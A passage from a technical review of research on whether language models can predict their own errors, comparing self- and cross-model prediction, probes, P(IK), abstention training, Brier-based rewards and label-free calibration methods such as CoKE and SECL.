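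| Whose answers | Predictor | Question alone | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every comparison, including those about Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute its large lead when Llama's answers were visible to Qwen knowing more about the subjects, so that it recognises more of the wrong answers.

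They base their conclusion mainly on accuracy, which was nearly the same for both predictors when they saw only the question. That comparison is weak because Qwen gets about 83.5% of MMLU right, so a predictor that always said "right" would have scored about as well as either model did on Qwen's answers (83.1% and 82.8%). AUROC is more informative, and averaging it over the two models cancels out Qwen's general superiority. From the question alone, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. When the answer is also visible, self-prediction averages 0.813 and cross-prediction 0.830. These results show no consistent advantage for self-prediction, though there could be a very small one when the predictor sees only the question.

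A test without fine-tuning gave similar results for five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers (0.79). Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.63 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B had 0.84 on Mistral's.

Adding other models' results to the training data can improve a model's predictions of its own correctness. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including itself, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own results. The larger set had eight times as many examples, which may account for some of the gain, but most of those examples came from other models.

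These are all open models, and most are small by current standards. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 among its 12 entries. In one of its nine tests, each model saw the exact questions of a capability test and predicted its success rate on different parts of it. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the actual rates. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.62, and the average of their actual results did best, at 0.83. Averaging helps because individual errors cancel out, but the models also tended to do well and badly on the same parts, so there was little to know that was specific to each one.

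Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' results and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This share was about 4% for capability and as high as 97% on some tests of how models follow rules while using tools. Across all nine tests, frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

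### Questions on which two models differ

The overlap between models can also hide privileged access. As an invented example, suppose Llama and Gemma answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and only one is right on the other 20. One predictor assumes that Llama got the same questions right as Gemma, so it is correct on 80 questions. Another uses a signal inside Llama that is also correct 80% of the time. Because the two predictors are equally accurate, comparing their scores would not reveal the second one's privileged access.

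| Result | Questions | Correct predictions from Gemma's results | Correct predictions from Llama's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Only Llama right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Only Gemma right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The totals are equal, though one predictor has no information specific to Llama. Only the 20 questions on which the models differ reveal this.

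Ashuach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched in whether they answered correctly on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers compared two kinds of probe, both trained to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A *self-probe* uses the target's activations at the end of the question, and a *peer probe* uses another model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over the best peer probe.

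They then tested the probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, but still trained them on all questions. If they had trained them only on disagreements, a peer probe could have learned to detect whether the peer would be right and predict the opposite for the target.

On this subset, self-probes beat peer probes in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three datasets). They had no advantage on either mathematics dataset. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and began to grow around layers 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects the retrieval of facts from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any model can read.

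The factual advantage averages about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

(AUROC of self-probe − AUROC of peer probe) / (1 − AUROC of peer probe).

In a rerun that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the statistically significant gains in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on trivia closed 6.8% of the gap between the best peer probe and a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the peer probe and about 0.53 for Gemma's self-probe. The same calculation gives about 0.49 and 0.50 for Llama, so on these questions a probe on Llama's own activations did hardly better than guessing. These figures are averages over layers, and choosing the best layer raised Gemma's gain to 0.08. Qwen3-32B showed significant gains on two of the three factual datasets.

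Ashuach and colleagues argue that the subset's greater difficulty can't explain the gap, because it should hurt both kinds of probe equally. However, the selection puts peer probes at a particular disadvantage, because the peer's result is always the opposite of the target's. Any trace of the peer's own success in its activations therefore favors the wrong prediction. Such a trace would itself be information specific to one model, so the result still supports the existence of privileged access. But it is little evidence of how useful that access is on ordinary questions, where the self-probes had no consistent lead.

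Much of the signal that the self-probes detect is also less private than it may seem, because it comes from familiarity with the subject of a question. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their performance above chance.

### Can a model report its own temperature?

How strict a test should be depends on what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. As an example, they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It answered correctly at both settings, saying "low" after writing that elephants are the largest land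 animals and "high" after writing about hordes stampeding for love.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad, because it would count a person who reads a thermometer to check for a fever as introspecting. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of compute or less.

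Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences, some their own and some from other models. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no more accurate on their own sentences.

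Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could judge its uncertainty by sampling several answers and comparing them. This would meet their definition but not the stricter one, because anyone who can query the model can draw the same samples with the same compute. If a model were trained to predict from the question alone how much its answers would vary, it would no longer need to sample them. Its estimate would count as privileged access if no outsider could match it using the same amount of compute.

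Even a very simple outside observer might predict as well as the model itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 models predicted labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input, as encoded before the model's first layer, did at least as well as the models. So a label computed from a model's activations can be predicted without access to them. Likewise, a model trained on the agreement among its own answers may learn only which kinds of wording go with answers that disagree.

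Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own states as such. A model that doesn't do this could still decline to answer the questions it would get wrong.

### Consequences for self-generated data

A model's own answers are worth collecting even if the model has no privileged access to its errors. In the experiments on correctness, both insiders and outsiders trained on the target model's record of right and wrong answers. The results show that another model can often use this record equally well, but they don't show that one model's record can replace another's. If Llama trained on labels of Gemma's correctness, about a fifth of the labels would be wrong for Llama on factual questions and about a quarter in mathematics.

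For factual questions, a model's activations also contain a small signal about its errors that other models lack. Training the model on how much its answers vary might teach it to use this signal. But the measured advantage is so small that most of any improvement would probably come from learning which names and subjects are unfamiliar.

In mathematics, the models' results differ even more often, but a model's activations at the end of the problem statement gave it no advantage in predicting where they differ. Training a model to state its confidence before it solves a problem would therefore mostly teach it which problems are hard for models like it. Information about a particular attempt has to come from the attempt itself, so the training data should include complete solutions and judgements made afterwards. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, so they don't show whether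 a model gains private information while it works. The MMLU results give little reason to expect that it does, since Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's finished answers.

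## What does a model learn when its own answers are graded from outside?

Most training for self-knowledge grades the model's own answers against an outside answer key. The resulting labels show what this particular model gets right and wrong. Label-free methods have to be judged against the results of this training.

### The common recipe

1. Take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one several times at a temperature above 0.
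2. Mark every answer against the key.
3. Turn the marks into a target, usually the share of answers that are right.
4. Train the model to produce that target when it sees the question.

Suppose the question is which US state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. In ten attempts, a model answers Idaho seven times, Texas twice and Wyoming once. Idaho is right, so the share correct is 0.7. Researchers have turned such marks into several kinds of target:

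| Kind of target | When the model answers Idaho | When it answers Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mark of the single answer | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Answer only if all ten were right | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The share of correct attempts is a suitable target for the model's confidence before it answers, because it is the same whichever answer the model then gives. The halfway target distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but still averages 0.7 over the ten attempts.

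The model's agreement here is also 0.7. If the model had instead answered Texas seven times and Idaho twice, its agreement would still be 0.7, but the share correct would be 0.2.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used the simplest form of the recipe. They drew ten solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained small models to state the fraction that were correct as their confidence. They call these labels "self-consistency" but computed them from the answer key. On new GSM8K problems, the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and its ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

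The gains were smaller on MATH-500, a set of harder problems not used in training. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63 and ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 57%, as the model began to write longer solutions and check its work when its confidence was low. If the model had kept stating the same high confidence, the extra right answers alone would have lowered ECE by about 0.15, roughly half the drop. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, AUROC on MATH-500 stayed at 0.60.

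A control experiment gives another reason to be careful with ECE. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, ECE on GSM8K was about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels, but still only about half its value before training. Much of the improvement therefore required no information about individual questions.

### P(True) and P(IK)

The approach goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who began by having models judge their own answers with P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the models gave most of their own answers a P(True) close to 0.5. Adding up to 20 marked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. It seems that the models learned from the marks how high to set their confidence, but already had most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Later work also uses P(True) as a training target without any labels.

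P(True) judges a particular answer, whereas P(IK) uses only the question. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues turned the 30 sampled answers to each question into labels. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". If the model outputs probability p for "I know", the total penalty on these copies is

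−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 2/3, the share correct.

They trained one version of a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia only and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. They trained neither version on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
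|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic, which suggests that its overall confidence level was wrong. On LAMBADA, its estimates were uniformly low, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would have given. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks, whereas training on all four tasks made the model overconfident on GSM8K. Choosing the right correction for a new task would therefore have required grading some answers to it.

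P(IK) did respond sensibly to information that was absent from training. The rodeo question comes from this study, and the model gave it a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the training questions had no accompanying articles. Useful hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints from other problems lowered it.

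Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text to find out how much of P(IK) is specific to one model. On 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the individual model, but it probably mostly measures how hard a question is for any similar model.

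### Teaching a model to decline

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to answer or decline, using the labels from their ten-out-of-ten rule. For a known question, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers. For all other questions, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. The table shows the results on new trivia questions, 45% of which the model knew by this rule.

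| Method | Right answers | Declined when unknown | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

Fine-tuning made the model more truthful but less useful. It answered only 6% of the questions incorrectly, but it also declined 43% of the questions it could have answered correctly (19.2% of all questions).

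Preference training reduced this loss of right answers, but the model also refused fewer of the questions it didn't know. The researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, sampled its replies to the other half, and paired good replies with bad ones. They ranked a right answer above a refusal if the model knew the answer, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it didn't. On Natural Questions, where the model knew only a quarter of the answers, preference training scored worse than fine-tuning alone (66.5% against 69.9%), because being more willing to answer helps less when the model knows less.

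Larger models also declined fewer questions that they could have answered correctly. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-70b-chat did so on 10.8% of questions, though it could also answer more questions than the smaller models before fine-tuning.

Training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from another model's answers lowered its truthful rate, to 69.0% with labels from Mistral 7B and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own answers. But the borrowed datasets also contained more refusals, which by itself would teach a model to decline more often. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having too many refusals from the effect of attaching them to the wrong questions.

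### How many labels it takes

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) report that about a thousand graded answers are enough to produce a useful estimate of whether a model's answer is right. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, in base and chat versions. Each model answered a question once, and a stronger model graded the answer by comparing it with the answer key. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to predict whether a given answer was right.

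They tested the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after removing the answer options so models had to write their own answers. Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and additional examples helped less after about 5,000. The linear probes described earlier needed similarly few labels.

The estimates carried over to social science, although the training data contained almost no questions about it. They also carried over between multiple-choice and open questions, though better from open to multiple-choice than the reverse. The trained models were less confident on SelfAware's unanswerable questions than the untrained models were. The estimates transferred better than P(IK) did in Kadavath and colleagues' work, but the comparison is uneven because these models had trained on 16 datasets rather than one to four, and most of the test questions were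 still exam questions.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to judge the answer itself or only to recognise subjects in which answers are often wrong. They kept each mark but replaced the model's answer with an unrelated wrong one, so that only the question could help predict the mark. Training on this altered data worked about as well as a probe on the unaltered data, but clearly worse than the full method. The trained models had therefore learned both to recognise hard subjects and to judge answers.

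A model that had not given the answers could also have the second ability. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama did, which agrees with the later MMLU experiments on Qwen and Llama.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning takes a different route. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

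R = Z − (q − Z)².

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state its confidence honestly. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and about 0.24 for stating 0.95. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

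The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier penalty, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, would also favour honest confidence. But an honest answer at 60% would then earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. Because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, Damani and colleagues restrict their guarantee to bounded penalties such as the Brier score.

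Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. It was then tested on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
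| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. Discrimination was nearly as good on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but ECE was seven times as high. The ECE of 0.03 is also weak evidence that the model learned which facts it lacks. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could have learned only to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing.

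Training on mathematics instead, with the Brier reward, gave an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained on the same kind of marks, did better on mathematics (0.78) but worse on other subjects (0.55). Even after training with the Brier reward, models sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

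*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward, already multiplied out. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo and colleagues then examined the model's activations at the point where it states its confidence. Before training, the activations corresponded to a high number for both right and wrong answers. After training, they corresponded to a low number for many of the wrong ones. The activations otherwise stayed similar, so Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already present. The similarity is only indirect evidence, but their conclusion would also explain why a thousand labels can be enough.

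In a second experiment, the model was trained to write a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the untrained model had left out the required final answer line in 41% of its replies, which could account for the whole gain.

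### Confidence that bunches at a few values

Two papers from September 2026 describe a weakness of training with these rewards. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. The models' stated confidence clustered on a few high values even when their answers were wrong, and in Qwen3-8B the clustering persisted throughout training with the Brier reward.

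This happens because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the remaining 1%. If it makes eight attempts per problem, then about 92% of the time none of them states 0.3, so training can't reward it. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In this example, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

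As a result, confidence hardly varied with difficulty. Accuracy was 39% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but average confidence was only 10% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during training, but in their benchmark averages, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.82 in mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the original.

To remedy this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 answers to each question and use the halfway target from the rodeo example. Most of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so they pick equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but its reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five reward-based methods they tried. With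 the Brier reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model to write a number. The method adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the probability of the first relative to the second. This value varies continuously, and training can adjust it directly on every attempt, without waiting for the model to try a better number. In mathematics, the method gave 372 distinct confidence cut-offs for accepting answers, compared with 15 under the Brier reward.

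Writing confidence as a number also discards information. Fan's group took a version of Qwen3-8B trained only for correctness and replaced its written confidence with the average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training.

In a single training run on mathematics, the two-token method reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.84 and 0.17 for the Brier reward. A model trained for correctness, with a separate output trained on graded answers, came close at 0.90 and 0.11. This design resembles P(IK), except that its input includes the answer as well as the question.

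### What the answer key adds

In the earlier example, agreement was 0.8 but only 60% of the answers were right. Marking 100 answers would reveal this gap, because it would estimate accuracy with a standard error of about 0.05. The model cannot compute the relationship between its agreement and its accuracy from its own output, but the marks measure it. Once this relationship is measured, the same correction applies to unmarked questions of the same kind.

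A correction for the whole group still treats a misconception like a fact the model knows. Telling the two apart requires marks on individual answers and some other difference between them that training can pick up. Marks don't guarantee that such a difference exists. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, still declined only a third of its associated errors after training on marked examples of them.

The measured link may also not hold for other kinds of question. In their first round of fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics. Its ECE on general questions fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had become less overconfident but slightly worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

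## Can confidence be trained without any outside labels?

A method that trains confidence without correct answers needs another signal to score the model's answers. Researchers have tried token probabilities, P(True), agreement between repeated answers, and the confidence of the base model from which a chat model was trained. In each case the questions come from existing datasets, but the fitting step doesn't use the correct answers. Labels can still have an influence before fitting, when researchers choose which models to study and how to set the constants.

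### Sorting questions by token probability

The method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, called CoKE, teaches a model to decline questions on which its own token probabilities are low. The researchers applied it to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

1. Have the model answer each training question from TriviaQA at temperature 0, and record the lowest probability it gave to any token of its answer.
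2. Sort the questions by this number. Treat the bottom 10% as unknown and the top 20% as known, and discard the rest. About 23,000 questions remain.
3. Ask about each remaining question in three ways: whether the model knows the answer, what the answer is, and whether it is sure of the answer it gave.
4. Fine-tune the model to keep its own answer to known questions and to admit ignorance on unknown ones, with a penalty if its three replies conflict.

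The penalty adds up (Pᵢ − Pⱼ)² over pairs of prompts, where P is the probability of the reply that training favours. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether it knows the answer, but gives being sure afterwards only 0.4, that pair adds 0.25. Fine-tuning changes only the attention weights. Earlier research suggests that facts are stored mostly in other weights, so the researchers hoped to change what the model says about its knowledge without altering the knowledge itself.

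The table gives awareness scores. A model that always answers would score 50, as would one that always abstains. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly. The first column of scores comes from a simpler method, which declines to answer when the product of the token probabilities falls below a cut-off. The researchers tuned this cut-off on labelled trivia questions.

| Model | Test questions | Cut-off tuned with labels | CoKE, no labels | Fine-tuning with labels |
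|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | TriviaQA | 75.3 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| 7B | Natural Questions | 65.0 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| 7B | PopQA | 74.4 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| 13B | TriviaQA | 70.7 | 73.3 | 82.0 |
| 13B | Natural Questions | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| 13B | PopQA | 72.1 | 76.4 | 73.6 |

Out of 100 trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model originally got 45 right and 55 wrong. After CoKE, it got 34 of those 45 right, and it corrected or declined to answer 41 of the 55 it had gotten wrong. Fine-tuning with labels worked better on trivia, where all the training questions came from. On the other two datasets, CoKE did better in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. The label-trained model declined unfamiliar questions too readily. On Natural Questions, its smaller version kept only 46% of its right answers, compared with 56% with CoKE.

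The trained model also seems to have learned more than its training signal. Among questions with the same lowest token probability, it more often declined to answer those it had originally got wrong.

Labels helped the researchers compare possible confidence signals, but the choice of signal hardly mattered. On trivia, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 with the lowest token probability, 74.9 with the first token's probability and 73.9 with the product of the token probabilities. The 10% and 20% shares matter more, because choosing them sensibly requires a rough idea of the model's accuracy. If the model could answer 95% of a question set, at least half of the bottom 10% would be questions it had answered correctly, and training would teach it to decline them. On Natural Questions, where the smaller model gets 17% right, at least a sixth of the top 20% would be errors marked as knowledge.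 Whatever the shares, CoKE will always treat misconceptions that a model states with high probability as known.

### Moving stated confidence towards P(True)

CoKE trains a decision to answer or decline. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train the confidence number itself. Their method, SECL, updates a model while it works through a stream of questions:

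1. The model answers and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The software averages over all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, with 0 counting as 0.05 and 9 as 0.95.
2. A frozen copy of the original model computes P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives. For multiple-choice questions the alternatives are the other options. For open questions the model makes up four.
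3. The software converts these values into the answer's share of the total.
4. If the share and the stated confidence differ by more than one digit, a small update moves the stated confidence towards the share.

The third step is there because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. A high P(True) means little if the alternatives get one too. With P₀ for the answer's P(True) and P₁, P₂ and so on for the alternatives, the share is

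s = P₀^(1/τ) / (P₀^(1/τ) + P₁^(1/τ) + P₂^(1/τ) + …),

where τ is a constant for each model. This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text prints exp(P/τ) in place of P^(1/τ), but with four alternatives and τ = 3, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, that formula could never exceed 0.26. The model is right 65% of the time, so its ECE would be at least 0.38. Hedna and colleagues report 0.12, so they probably used the appendix's version.

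Suppose the model states 0.9 confidence in an answer. The frozen copy gives the answer a P(True) of 0.8 and the four alternatives 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With τ = 1, the share is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4, so the stated confidence is too high by this standard. SECL does not train the model to say 0.4 immediately. With c for the stated confidence, the target is

c + 0.5 × clip(s − c, −0.15, 0.15),

where "clip" limits the difference to at most 0.15 in either direction. Here the difference of −0.5 becomes −0.15, so the target is 0.9 − 0.075 = 0.825. The loss is the squared distance, (0.9 − 0.825)² ≈ 0.006, and the software makes three passes of training on it, changing only a small set of added weights. The limit stops one bad judgement from doing much damage. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on the share directly, ECE was 0.085 instead of 0.052.

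Hedna (2026), in a master's thesis also titled *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, explains why the training target, P(True), comes from a frozen copy of the model. If the model being trained supplied P(True), any drift in its judgements would also shift the target, and nothing would stop the two from drifting together.

SECL saves computation by training only in bursts of 50 questions, which begin when the model's output becomes more uncertain than its running average. The small updates have to accumulate. When the researchers reset the added weights after every question, ECE was 0.237, worse than with no training.

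### Better calibration, weaker discrimination

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on a stream of 2,000 questions, with 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC Challenge (a school science exam), and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). In the table, "signal" is the share computed from P(True), and "before" and "after" refer to stated confidence.

| Model | ECE before | ECE of signal | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC of signal | AUROC after |
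|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8B) | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, with accuracy almost unchanged. AUROC rose for one model and fell for the other three, ending well below the signal's AUROC in all four.

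Judging by the Brier scores, the trained confidence revealed little about individual answers. A model that always states its average accuracy a, like model B in the first section's example, has a Brier score of a(1 − a). SECL scored slightly better than this constant on Llama 3.2 3B (0.241 against 0.244) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.222 against 0.229), but worse on Gemma (0.254 against 0.250) and Phi (0.251 against 0.223). Computing the constant requires labels, so coming close to it without any is a real result, though only about the overall confidence level.

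This also suggests how a trained model can be better calibrated than the signal it learned from. Suppose a signal assigns a confidence of 0.8 to half of a model's answers, of which 65% are right, and 0.4 to the other half, of which 55% are right. Its ECE is 0.15. A model trained on this signal that states 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero, because 60% of all the answers are right, but its confidence no longer distinguishes answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

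Hedna and colleagues instead argue that the model generalised beyond its training signal. The lower AUROC fits the averaging explanation better, although the averaging was incomplete, since Llama 3.2 3B still stated confidences from 0.05 to 0.85. The small amount of training also supports the averaging explanation, because Gemma's large improvement came from bursts covering only 119 questions, far too few to teach a model which facts it lacks.

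The loss is most obvious on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, the errors that agreement misses. The P(True) signal still separated right answers from wrong ones there, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.77 for Phi. Training did not transfer this information to the models' stated confidence, which had AUROCs of 0.45, 0.34 and 0.41 afterwards.

The gains in calibration also depend on the order of the questions. With the four datasets in reverse order, ECE fell by only 16% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31% for Phi. On a stream twice as long, Phi's ECE was higher with SECL than without it (0.259 against 0.192), though its AUROC reached 0.71.

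A simpler option for anyone who has labels is to fit a temperature to the P(True) signal, which gave Llama 3.2 3B an ECE of 0.029 and kept AUROC at 0.69. SECL's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation, averaging between two and five passes through the model per question, while computing the signal takes about six.

### Does the signal set the ceiling?

Hedna and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal limits what the training can achieve. Their main evidence is a run on Llama 3.2 3B that used agreement among ten answers, instead of P(True), as the target. ECE rose to 0.432, two and a half times its value before training. They attribute the increase to the target, because agreement is often close to 1 even for wrong answers.

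The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Agreement used directly had an ECE of 0.093 on the same questions and an AUROC of 0.73, which was higher than the P(True) signal's. (These figures are for the majority answer, which was right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the model's single answer.) A student that had copied agreement faithfully would have been reasonably calibrated.

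Overconfidence can't explain the whole error either. Stated confidence cannot exceed 0.95 in this setup, and the model was right 56.4% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.386. Some answers must have received too little confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.44, below chance. Training with this target went wrong for a reason the paper does not establish. Still, the run shows that label-free training can make confidence much worse, and that detecting the problem requires an answer key.

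### Where labels enter SECL

The training loop uses no labels, but several decisions around it did.

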